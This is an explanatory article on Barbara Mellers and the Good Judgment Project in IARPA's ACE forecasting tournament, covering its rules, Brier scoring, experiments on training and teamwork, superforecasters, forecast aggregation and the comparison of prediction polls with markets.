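# Barbara Mellers and the Good Judgment Project in the IARPA Forecasting Tournament, 2011–2015

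## What was the ACE tournament, and what did Barbara Mellers do in it?

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) was a team of university researchers who recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of world events, such as whether a president would leave office by a certain date or whether North Korea would launch a new missile. From 2011 to 2015, the team competed in a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, funded and refereed the tournament. Psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania and Don Moore of the University of California, Berkeley, led the project. Five teams started the tournament, and the GJP won by such a large margin that IARPA funded no other team from the third year on.

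The tournament's name, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, is intelligence jargon. An "estimate" is a forecast, and a "contingent" estimate is a forecast of what will happen if something else happens first, such as a US action. "Aggregative" means that many people's judgments are combined into one number. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the contest also tested competing scientific views on whether anyone can make such judgments more accurate, and how best to try.

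### Why IARPA wanted better forecasts

US intelligence agencies did not have adequate warning of the September 11, 2001 attacks. Less than two years later, the United States went to war in Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Telling analysts to be more alarmed, or to be less alarmed, could not have prevented both errors, because the first was a missed threat and the second was a false alarm.

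In *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a briefing for would-be competitors, IARPA's Jason Matheny (2010) described more everyday weaknesses. Agencies mostly made their forecasts in words, usually relied on one analyst or a small group, and generally didn't quantify disagreement among analysts.

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported a 20-year study of 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions. The experts' forecasts of political and economic trends were no more reliable than those of non-experts, according to Penn Almanac's *Two New PIK Professors*. Tetlock later told Omnia, the magazine of Penn's School of Arts and Sciences, that the intelligence community "saw the book as a challenge."

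That is Tetlock's impression, but there is some support for it. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the call for proposals, cites the book alongside other research on combining forecasts. IARPA argued in the call that many events that matter to national security leave too little data for statistical forecasting, so agencies must rely on human judgment. It also argued that individual experts, and groups of experts who talk a question through, are consistently less accurate than a mathematical combination of many independent judgments. A plain average and a prediction market, in which people trade contracts on events and the price serves as the forecast, had both proved hard to beat. Some recent work suggested that giving more weight to certain forecasts, such as those from people with a good record or a particular style of thinking, would do better still. IARPA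 wanted someone to try this with detailed data on large numbers of people, which nobody had done.

### The rules of the tournament

IARPA issued the call on June 30, 2010, with a deadline of August 18. It offered one year of funding and three optional further years, and warned that teams showing only minor improvements would not get the extra years. IARPA planned to start in 2010 and finish in 2014, but the first questions went out in September 2011.

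Every team had to answer the same questions, about 100 a year, on politics, military affairs, economics, science and society. Most would resolve within one to twelve months, though some could take longer. Teams could nominate questions, but IARPA's program manager chose them. One sample question in the call was whether "Country X" would default on its sovereign debt in 2011.

Each team kept a current forecast on every open question, and IARPA averaged the forecast's accuracy over the whole time the question was open. A team therefore scored much better if it was right early than if it was right only near the end.

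Each team also had to recruit its own volunteers, who agreed not to take part in any other ACE study. Teams had to explain how their volunteers resembled intelligence analysts, a group that varies widely in age, training and experience. Keeping the volunteers separate prevented one team's training or feedback from affecting another's results. But it also meant that a team could win by finding better forecasters as well as by having better methods, and no one could tell from the final ranking alone how much each had contributed.

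Teams could not pay for accuracy. They could compensate volunteers modestly for their time, at the same rate for everyone, but could reward good forecasting only with things like certificates, medals or pins. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar that Mellers also attended, Tetlock (2015) said the project paid its very best forecasters the same as everybody else and that they competed for status.

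The government's evaluators recruited a separate control group and used the unweighted average of its forecasts as a benchmark for measuring progress. IARPA expected each team's combined forecast to beat this benchmark by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and more than 50 percent in the fourth. Matheny's briefing in May 2010 had included a draft five-year schedule with a target of 65 percent in the fourth year, but the June call replaced it. In 2015 Tetlock recalled the targets as 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, which matches neither the briefing nor the call.

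The teams decided nearly everything else, including how to ask for forecasts, how to combine them, and what feedback to give. The tournament therefore compared each team's methods as a whole, and could show which team forecast best but not why. To find out why, the GJP ran randomized experiments within its own entry.

### The Brier score

For questions with distinct outcomes, IARPA graded forecasts by what its call named the "mean quadratic score." Forecasters usually call this the Brier score, after G. W. Brier, who published it in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. For a question with $R$ possible outcomes it is

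$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{R} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely, and so 10% likely not to happen. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.5 either way. Lower scores are better, so saying 90% instead of 50% improves the score by 0.48 if the event happens and worsens it by 1.12 if it does not.

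The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes a yes-or-no event has probability $p$ but reports $f$. The score that forecaster should expect is

$$2(f-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when $f = p$. Someone who believes an event is 90% likely can expect a score of 0.18 by reporting 90% and 0.20 by reporting 100%. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so even a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would not average zero.

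A person's score is averaged over time in the same way as a team's. If a question is open for 100 days, someone who says 50% for the first 90 days and then, correctly, 100% for the last 10 scores 0.45, hardly better than the 0.5 they would have scored by staying at 50%. If the control group had averaged 0.40 (a made-up figure), a team would have met the yearly targets by scoring 0.32 or lower in the first year, 0.26 or lower in the second and 0.20 or lower in the third.

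### What Mellers brought to the project

Before ACE, Mellers mostly studied how people depart from rational choice. Mellers told Alyson Krueger, in a 2022 article for *The Penn Gazette*, that the aim had been to explain these departures and represent them mathematically. The research covered how emotions, past mistakes, attitudes to risk and ideas of fairness affect people's decisions. By the early 2010s, describing errors no longer seemed enough. "I sort of flipped the frame," said Mellers, who became more interested in how to help people judge better.

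In their 2011 article *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers argued that intelligence agencies were stuck in a game of "accountability ping-pong." Critics demand more warnings after a missed attack and fewer after a false alarm. The agencies respond by changing their threshold for sounding the alarm, which doesn't improve their accuracy.

The argument borrows from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a real signal from noise. Two analysts can be equally good at telling unstable regimes from stable ones but differ in how readily they issue warnings. The one who warns freely catches most of the coups but raises many false alarms, while the one who warns rarely misses most of the coups but raises few false alarms. Blame can push the first to warn less or the second to warn more, but it doesn't make either of them better at telling the regimes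 apart.

Tetlock and Mellers argued that it might help to have analysts give numerical probabilities for precisely defined events, score those numbers, and use the scores to find out which kinds of training and selection work. Verbal forecasts can't be scored this way, because a reader may take "could" to mean 20% or 80%, and an analyst can claim afterward to have been right in either case. The agencies taught all their trainees "structured analytical techniques" to counter bias, but Tetlock and Mellers pointed out that there was no evidence the techniques worked as the courses assumed.

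Tetlock and Mellers took seriously the objection that intelligence agencies deal with one-off events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, that have no record of past frequencies, and that a 90% forecast is not necessarily wrong if the event fails to happen. They accepted both points but replied that a long run of forecasts is informative even when a single one is not, because one can check whether events that analysts call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. This check requires many questions with clear answers, which ACE was about to provide.

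They also wanted political opponents to take part in "adversarial collaboration," where both sides agree in advance on a test that could change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had developed the idea for scientific disputes, and Mellers had published one such collaboration with him and Ralph Hertwig in 2001. Tetlock and Mellers called their curves of possible improvement "purely speculative." They also warned that if an agency published its scores, prediction markets might turn out to beat it and policymakers might then ignore it. The article appeared a year after IARPA's call, so it cannot have prompted the tournament, but it is evidence of the ideas the two brought to it.

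### The application and the move to Penn

Mellers and Tetlock, who are married, had mostly worked apart before they applied to IARPA together. Tetlock told The Daily Pennsylvanian that this was "the biggest collaboration we've done in our careers" (*U. appoints two new 'path-breaking' professors*, 2010).

The application seems to date from the summer of 2010. IARPA issued its call at the end of that June, and the other dates fit, although Mellers places the start of the story "in the summer of 2009" in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. She recalls that IARPA took three or four months to accept the proposal, and that by then the couple were leaving Berkeley for Penn. Penn Today's *Penn announces two new PIK professors* lists both as visiting professors from September 2010, with permanent appointments from January 1, 2011. Krueger puts their arrival at around September 2011, when the tournament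 opened, which is about a year too late.

The move split the team between two universities. Some of the funding still had to pass through Berkeley, so IARPA's web page for the program, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists Berkeley, not Penn, as the prime contractor. Moore directed the Berkeley group, which Mellers remembers as five or ten students and faculty, while Mellers and Tetlock recruited another 20 or 25 people at Penn. Some online accounts wrongly place Moore at Penn. The Good Judgment Project (2012) listed Moore under Berkeley on its own site, and the 2014 paper on the tournament's first two years gives the same affiliation.

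### Who did what

The contribution statement in that 2014 paper is the best evidence of how the work was divided. According to it, Mellers and Tetlock developed the study's concept and design. Twelve people, including Mellers and Moore but not Tetlock, carried out the testing, data collection, model building and analysis. Mellers wrote the first draft, and Tetlock and Moore were among those who revised it. Of the three leaders, only Mellers is listed at every stage from design to draft.

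Others did much of the technical work. Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist at Penn, helped develop the methods for combining forecasts, and Jonathan Baron, a Penn psychologist who studies decision-making, helped analyze the results.

The statement covers one paper, though, and it credits the design to Mellers and Tetlock jointly. Scoring political forecasts against events clearly goes back to Tetlock's earlier study. It is much harder to say which of the two first proposed training the volunteers, having them work in teams, or grouping the best of them together. In interviews, both Mellers and Tetlock use "we" when describing these decisions.

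## How were volunteers recruited, and what did the experiments test?

The GJP looked for forecasters through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Warren Hatch, who worked on Wall Street, found an invitation to forecast on Tetlock's website after reading Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. Michael Story joined because of a forwarded email, as Story recalled in Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015). Welton Chang, who later joined the project's research staff as a graduate student, told Luckbox that a former college adviser had sent a note about it.

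### Who joined, and who stayed

Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete psychological and political tests that took about two hours on average. The tests measured reasoning, skill with numbers, open-mindedness and political knowledge, so that the researchers could later check which of these were associated with accurate forecasting. Mellers and colleagues report that the people who qualified in the first two years had an average age of 36, and that 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and 64% had some postgraduate training. People willing to take two hours of tests to forecast foreign elections are not typical of the public, so the results may not apply to people who wouldn't have volunteered.

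The project paid volunteers $150 for Year 1 (September 2011 to April 2012) and $250 for Year 2 (June 2012 to April 2013), plus a $100 bonus for those who came back. Volunteers had to forecast on at least 25 questions a year to be paid, but the amount didn't depend on their accuracy. By Year 4, forecasters were spending about four hours a week on the task, so $250 for a nine-month season came to less than $2 an hour. The project recognized accurate forecasters on a leaderboard, which showed the scores of the top 10% in each experimental group.

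Year 1 began with 2,246 participants and Year 2 with 1,648. Luckbox, which interviewed Mellers years later, reports 3,000 to 4,000 for the same period. The two published counts add up to 3,894, so Luckbox's range may include returning volunteers twice.

Only 7% of participants dropped out in Year 1 and 3% in Year 2. Mellers and colleagues suggest that the Year 2 rate was so low because 86% of that year's participants had taken part before and knew what to expect. Both rates seem to cover only people who quit during a season. If 86% of the 1,648 Year 2 participants were returning, about 1,400 of the original 2,246 came back and more than a third did not.

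In Year 3, after IARPA had stopped funding the other teams, some of their volunteers joined the GJP. Near the end of that year, Tetlock and Elaine Rich, a pharmacist and one of the project's best forecasters, gave an interview on National Public Radio. According to Luckbox, 20,000 people then signed up for Year 4, but many quit when they saw how much work it was, and about 5,000 forecasters remained at the end. Some of those 5,000 had presumably joined in earlier years, so no more than about a quarter of the newcomers stayed.

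### The Year 1 experiment

The researchers wanted to know whether training improves forecasting, and whether people forecast better alone or together. They combined each of three kinds of training with each of four ways of working, and randomly assigned volunteers to the resulting 12 groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a large difference in accuracy later is probably due to the treatment. Combining the treatments also shows whether training helps people in teams as much as people working alone.

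One third of the groups got no training. The others took an online module of about 45 minutes at the start of the season. It included questions to check their understanding, and they could return to it at any time.

"Scenario training" taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and use decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. It closely resembled the training intelligence agencies already gave their analysts, which Tetlock and Mellers had criticized as untested.

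In "probability training", volunteers learned to start with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and check how often the outcome had occurred. They learned to average multiple estimates, such as those from polls, statistical models and expert panels. The module also covered common errors, including overconfidence, looking only for evidence that supports one's own view, and ignoring how rare an event usually is.

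One question from September 2011 shows how forecasting from past frequencies works and how it can go wrong. It asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

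Someone who forecast 15% throughout would score about 1.44, and that forecast may have been reasonable. One question is weak evidence of whether training works, so Mellers and colleagues used 199 over the two years.

The four ways of working were:

- **Independent:** people forecast alone.
- **Crowd-belief:** people forecast alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts.
- **Team:** people worked online in groups of up to 25.
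- **Prediction market:** people traded contracts on the events.

Each of the first three had good arguments for it. The errors of people working alone tend to cancel out in the average, but these people can't share what they know. Team members can, but they may also leave the work to others or agree too quickly. Showing people the crowd's numbers was a compromise, with the risk that people would simply copy the numbers. Terry Murray, who worked on the project, told Krueger, "We weren't sure if teams wouldn't just be jumping off a cliff together."

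Teams used a website to share news articles, explain their forecasts and criticize each other's reasoning. They had no appointed leader, and most members went by usernames (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018, *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*). Members entered separate forecasts, so they didn't have to agree. The project scored a team by its median member, not its average, to encourage harmony. Explaining a forecast was optional, but Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, count 424,764 written explanations from the project's four seasons.

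Teams got extra instruction in how to explain a forecast, give useful criticism and insist on good evidence, so the experiment measured the combined effect of teamwork and this instruction.

### The Year 2 experiment

In Year 2, the researchers kept what had worked best. They dropped the crowd-belief groups and no longer offered scenario training separately, which left two levels of training (none or probability) and three ways of working (alone, in a team or in a market). They also cut the maximum team size to 15 and added the elite teams described below as another condition.

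In Year 2, volunteers whose group still existed stayed in it, and the researchers reassigned most of the others at random. Some people who had taken scenario training in Year 1 were therefore placed in the "untrained" group. If they remembered any of that training, the experiment would have understated its benefit.

### What training and teamwork achieved

Teamwork and training both improved accuracy in both years. In Year 1, teams were more accurate than people who could see the crowd's forecasts, who were more accurate than people working alone. Probability training helped more than scenario training, which was better than no training. The difference between the two kinds of training was small, and among people who worked alone there was none, with both improving scores by about 10%.

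The table below gives the average Year 2 Brier scores (lower is better) that Mellers and colleagues report for questions open for at least a month.

| Group in Year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Regular team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Regular team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
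| Elite teams (superforecasters) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In a question's last week, untrained individuals averaged a score of 0.26, regular teams 0.16 and superforecasters 0.07. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would get those scores by assigning a probability of about 64%, 72% or 81% to the outcome that happened. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

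Teamwork helped more than training. In the last week, putting untrained people in teams improved their scores by 0.10, while training people who worked alone improved theirs by 0.02.

Training did little for regular teams. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week, better in the middle weeks (0.28 against 0.32), and no better in the last week, possibly because teammates already catch many of the mistakes that training is meant to prevent. That would fit another Year 2 result, that untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else.

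Mellers told Krueger that some teams "met once or twice, and it fell apart." Members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both years. This doesn't prove that commenting helps, because people who know more about a question may also have more to say about it.

Mellers and her colleagues had expected training to work by reducing bias (errors that lean consistently in one direction). They later tested this with a statistical model that separates bias from noise (random scatter in people's judgments) and from the amount of useful information people have. To their surprise, more than half of the improvement from training, from teamwork and from the elite teams came from less noise (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*).

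### A dispute over what improved

Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so they could get better scores by picking easy questions or by waiting until the outcome was nearly certain.

In 2014, Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question, so that picking easy questions would not help. They also checked whether trained people and team members did better only because they started at different times or updated more often. The effects of training and teamwork remained after they accounted for these differences.

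Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) questioned the benefits of training and teamwork in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*. They reanalyzed the data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their answers. Once they controlled for extraneous variables, these benefits shrank or largely vanished, and in some cases training or teamwork seemed to make people worse at forecasting.

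Mellers disagrees, arguing in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, a research proposal, that knowing which questions to answer and when is part of being a good forecaster. The proposal invites Hauenstein's group to help run a new tournament in which everyone would answer the same questions within the same period and the researchers would again vary training and teamwork.

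The project assigned people at random, so there is good evidence that training and teamwork improved scores. The dispute is about how they did so. This matters to an intelligence agency because it can't skip the hard questions or wait until the answer is obvious, so it would gain much less from training that mainly taught people to time their forecasts well. The tournament Mellers proposes would test this much better than another analysis of the old data.

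### How the project chose its superforecasters

After Year 1, the project picked 60 top performers, five from each of the 12 experimental groups, and put them in five teams of 12. It called them "superforecasters" and described them as the top 2%, although 60 out of 2,246 is closer to 3%. Candidates must have made forecasts on at least 45 questions. If someone declined, the project invited the next most accurate person, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Hatch, who was still on a regular team, noticed only that some of the better members had "disappeared." He 
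began to copy their habits, such as updating often and explaining each forecast, and received an invitation a year later.

Before the results came in, the project asked experts what to expect, and they disagreed. Some thought the title "superforecaster" would make people too sure of themselves. Others thought the best forecasters would stimulate one another, as able students sometimes do when a school groups them together. The most pessimistic expected the superforecasters to regress toward the mean.

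Regression to the mean happens whenever a score depends partly on luck. The people at the top of a ranking tend to be both good and lucky, and their luck usually doesn't last. In a simple model, if a group scores $z_1$ standard deviations better than average in one year, its expected score the next year is

$$E[z_2] = r\,z_1$$

where $r$ is the correlation between people's scores in the two years. If forecasting were all luck, $r$ would be 0 and the superforecasters would be average in Year 2. If $r$ were 0.5, a group that had been two standard deviations better than average would be only one standard deviation better the next year.

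Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters did not regress toward the mean in Year 2, when they beat every other group by a wide margin. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they maintained their performance for a second year. This is strong evidence that forecasting takes skill, because people who had only been lucky would have become less accurate.

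It also suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. Even very skilled people should fall back a little toward the average, because any ranking partly reflects luck. If the superforecasters did not, something in Year 2 probably improved their forecasting. Mellers and colleagues similarly concluded that forecasting is at least partly a skill, and that the top performers developed it faster by working together.

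### What made the superforecasters better?

Mellers told Luckbox that the elite teams were "our best, strongest intervention." The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for training and regular teams, because the project chose the superforecasters for their accuracy rather than at random. It also changed several things at once, giving them a flattering title, very able teammates and probability training, which many of them had not had in Year 1.

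Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of regular teams. On average, they answered 95 questions, compared with 61, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. Frequent updating helps a forecaster's score, which covers every day a question is open. This comparison can't show how much of the superforecasters' lead came from their ability, their title, their teammates or their effort. Hauenstein and colleagues add that superforecasters differed from other people in how strategically they responded, which makes the causes even harder to separate.

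In 2014, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that the "How super are supers?" debate was continuing, and they planned experiments to help settle it. They wanted to know how well the superforecasters would have done without the title, and how well regular forecasters would have done if told they were "late bloomers" with great promise.

Horowitz and colleagues, who included Mellers and Tetlock, later answered part of the question by comparing people who had only just qualified for an elite team with people who had only just missed out. The two groups had been almost equally accurate in Year 1, so which of them qualified was largely a matter of chance. This method, called regression discontinuity, comes close to a randomized experiment for people near the cutoff.

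Invited forecasters did better in Year 2 by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). The comparison included invited people who declined, so the effect of joining was probably larger. Selection alone therefore can't explain the superforecasters' results.

Horowitz and colleagues compared everything that came with being on an elite team with staying in an ordinary group, and some of the people who just missed selection were still working alone. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from being in any team at all, or from the training. They say their method can't show exactly why the elite teams did better. The 2015 paper's description of superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created" fits this evidence well, but nobody knows how large each part is.

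### How the training changed

The project rewrote its training every year but always kept it to about an hour. In Year 2 it merged the scenario and probability lessons into one module and added graphics and more quizzes. It used the acronym CHAMP for the probability lessons, with C standing for comparison classes (also called reference classes) and P for predictable biases.

In Year 3 the acronym grew to CHAMPS KNOW. P now stood for post-mortems, or reviews of past forecasts, and the new S stood for selecting the right questions, meaning those where a forecaster had an advantage over others. KNOW was a short course in political science that covered the main political players, international norms and institutions, other political perspectives, and "wildcard" events that could upset a forecast. In Year 4 the project changed the S to advice about how much effort to put into each question. So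 for at least one year, the training taught the kind of question selection that Hauenstein and colleagues wanted to separate from ability.

Training improved the scores of people who worked alone by about 12% in Year 2, but by only 6% in Year 3 and 7% in Year 4. The exact figures for the later years are uncertain because each comparison involved only a little over 200 people. People who had already forecast for a year or more were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

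In Year 4 the project also asked trained forecasters to tick which of the ten principles they had used each time they explained a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than the rest. Forecasts that mentioned post-mortems were less accurate, probably because people tend to review their reasoning after a bad result. Considering other perspectives, one of the four political science principles, was also linked to less accurate forecasts, and the other three were not linked to better ones. Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized test of each principle, which the project never ran.

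## Why did the project beat the competing teams?

Because each team recruited its own volunteers, the project's win is harder to explain than the results of its experiments.

### The four rivals

Besides Berkeley, IARPA lists four prime contractors. All of them were looking for better ways to combine many people's forecasts:

- **Applied Research Associates** ran a forecasting website, and researchers such as Turner and Steyvers built statistical models that allowed for differences in skill and corrected common distortions in people's probabilities.
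- **Draper Laboratory** led a team called SPADE. According to Draper, it planned to give more weight to people whose forecasts were surprisingly consistent with one another, a method developed by Drazen Prelec of MIT.
- **George Mason University** ran a prediction market called DAGGRE and tried to improve it by breaking questions into related parts.
- **Jacobs**, an engineering company, ran a project called INFORMED from Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its notice on SciStarter promised a group forecast more accurate than any individual's, and its full name refers to the "models behind experts' decisions."

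These competing teams were well funded. George Mason University (2011) valued its contract at up to nearly $8.2 million over four years, and Washington Technology's *Jacobs works to boost ODNI’s forecasting capabilities* (2011) valued Jacobs's at up to about $11 million.

Popular accounts name different rivals. Krueger, for example, writes that the project beat the University of Michigan by 30% and MIT by 70%, but neither university was a prime contractor. "Michigan" is probably the Jacobs team, since the university is in Ann Arbor, and "MIT" is probably Draper's team, which included MIT's Prelec.

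### How large was the margin?

The published margins are all percentages. Readers of the forum thread *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?* looked for each team's Brier scores and could not find them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, inferred from Tetlock's figures that "60% better" means a Brier score 60% lower, such as 0.20 instead of 0.50.

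On a yes-or-no question, that is the difference between giving the outcome that happens a 50% probability and giving it about 68%. It doesn't mean being right 60% more often.

The margins also have different baselines. The table includes figures from IARPA's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, from Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, and from Good Judgment Inc., which Mellers and Tetlock founded in 2015.

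| The project compared with | Margin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Government benchmark | About 70% after two years | *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* |
| Government benchmark | 60% in Year 1, 78% in Year 2 | Tetlock's book, quoted by Kokotajlo |
| Its own untrained volunteers working alone | 60% | Tetlock and colleagues |
| Other teams | 40% | Tetlock and colleagues |
| Other teams | 35% to 72% | Good Judgment Inc. |

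These figures can't all describe the same comparison. If the benchmark scored 0.50 and the project 0.15, a gain of 70%, then a rival that the project beat by 40% would have scored 0.25, which is 50% better than the benchmark. But according to the case study, the project improved on the benchmark by more than the other four teams combined. If "combined" means added together, those four improved on it by less than 18% on average. The sources may use different periods or different versions of the project's forecast. *HFC Proposers Day*, IARPA's slides for a later program, gives the gain over benchmark methods only as more than 50%.

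Even that was enough to meet IARPA's target for the final year. Tetlock says the project beat that target in Year 1 and every year afterward. George Mason's market closed when IARPA stopped funding the rivals after Year 2. But IARPA still thought the team's approach worth funding, since it then paid for the market's successor, SciCast, which covered science and technology. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) describes both markets.

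### The project's own explanation

Tetlock and colleagues attributed the win to better forecasters, training, teams or markets, and better statistics. They credited roughly 10% to each of the first three and a further 35% to the statistics.

These figures can't be added up to 65% because they measure different things. The training figure compares trained people with untrained people, the figure for teams and markets compares them with people working alone, and the 35% is the gain over an unweighted average. Only the figure for better forecasters compares the project with its rivals, and it is ambiguous. "Roughly 10% of the advantage" could mean that better forecasters cut the error by 10%, or that they explain a tenth of the lead.

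If each factor cut the remaining error by its stated percentage, about 47% of the error would be left (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65). That reduction of about 53% is not far from the reported margins, and the superforecaster teams, which aren't among the four factors, could explain some of the difference. But the calculation assumes that the effects don't overlap, and in Year 2 some did, since training helped people in teams less than people working alone.

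### How the project combined its forecasts

The project had to turn thousands of individual forecasts into one number per question each day. Its algorithm changed over the years but had three main parts.

The project's algorithm gave more weight to more accurate forecasters. By Year 4, the most accurate forecaster on the regular teams counted about 16 times as much as the median one, according to Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) in *Crowd Prediction Systems*. The algorithm also gave extra weight to people who updated their forecasts often, spent more time on the site or did well on the entry tests, but these factors mattered less.

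The project's algorithm gave recent forecasts more weight because older ones didn't reflect the latest news. In Year 1, a forecast's weight decayed exponentially, with a time constant of "a couple days" (Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, *The Good Judgment Project*, 2012). If the constant was two days, a four-day-old forecast counted about 14% as much as a new one. By Year 4, the algorithm used only the most recent 20% of regular teams' forecasts on each question.

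**Extremizing.** Finally, the algorithm moved the weighted average $p$ away from 50%, using the formula

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the push. If $a$ is 1, nothing changes, and an average of exactly 50% stays where it is.

IARPA's case study gives the example of an average of 70% that becomes 90%. The formula raises the odds to the power $a$. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1. So $2.33^a$ must equal 9, which gives

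$$a = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln(7/3)} \approx 2.6$$

In Year 1 the project used values of 3 to 4, which would turn 70% into 93% to 97%. In Year 4 it used 1.5 for regular teams, which would turn 70% into 78%, and 1.32 for superforecasters, which would turn 70% into 75%.

Extremizing a forecast from 70% to 90% improves the Brier score by 0.16 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.64 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the score on average only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than 80% of the time. By Year 4 the project was choosing $a$ by checking which value would have worked best in earlier seasons.

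### Why averages are too cautious

Ungar and colleagues explain that people who know little about a question should stay close to 50%, which pulls the crowd's average toward the middle. Suppose half the crowd knows enough to say 90%, while the other half knows nothing and says 50%. The average is 70%, although the well-informed answer is 90%.

The average can be too cautious even when everyone is equally well informed, if they know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces and knew they were independent could multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 5.4) and say 84%. If both had read the same article, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident.

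Extremizing helped superforecasters less because they shared what they found with their teammates. At the Edge seminar, Kahneman asked whether they would do better if they worked separately and the project then extremized their forecasts. Tetlock replied that extremizing brought little benefit even across elite teams that hardly communicated. Mellers said that superforecasters pooled so much information that they knew far more in total than ordinary forecasters.

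Year 4 provided a rough test of Kahneman's idea, because some superforecasters traded in a prediction market instead of working in teams. Extremizing the market's prices improved its Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the elite teams' 0.156. So separating superforecasters and extremizing the result worked about as well as putting them in teams, but no better. The test was rough because traders could still learn from one another through the price.

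The same study suggests that the algorithm mattered less by Year 4 than the 35% figure implies. For regular teams, the full algorithm scored 0.203 and a plain average of everyone's latest forecasts scored 0.228, a difference of 11%. For elite teams, the difference was 6%. Teammates had already shared much of what they knew, which may have left the algorithm less to correct. Tetlock told the seminar that extremizing often makes ordinary forecasters almost as accurate as superforecasters, but in Year 4 even a plain average of the elite teams' forecasts (0.166) beat the full algorithm applied to regular teams.

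### Polls against markets

Prediction markets are supposed to be the most efficient way to combine what a crowd knows, so in theory they should "always win," as Tetlock put it in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The project tested this by randomly assigning some volunteers to trade with play money and others to state probabilities directly in a prediction poll.

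The first results, in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, came from more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the polls in both seasons. But once the researchers applied the algorithm, team polls beat the market, especially in the early days of long questions.

That market matched buyers with sellers, so it could stall when few people wanted to trade. In Year 3 the project compared it with a design by Robin Hanson, an economist on the rival George Mason team. In Hanson's design, a computer program is always available to trade and adjusts the price after each purchase. In the project's version, buying 100 shares at an opening price of $50 would raise the price to about $60. The new market scored 0.211 and the older one 0.245, and the new market's advantage was clearest on questions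 with few traders.

In Year 4 the project compared Hanson's design with team polls. These are the average Brier scores on 136 questions:

| | Market | Team poll with full algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Polls did slightly better in both rows, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Using superforecasters mattered more, improving the score by about 21% across the two systems. Superforecasters were not randomly assigned to polls or markets, though, so the comparison in the second row is weaker.

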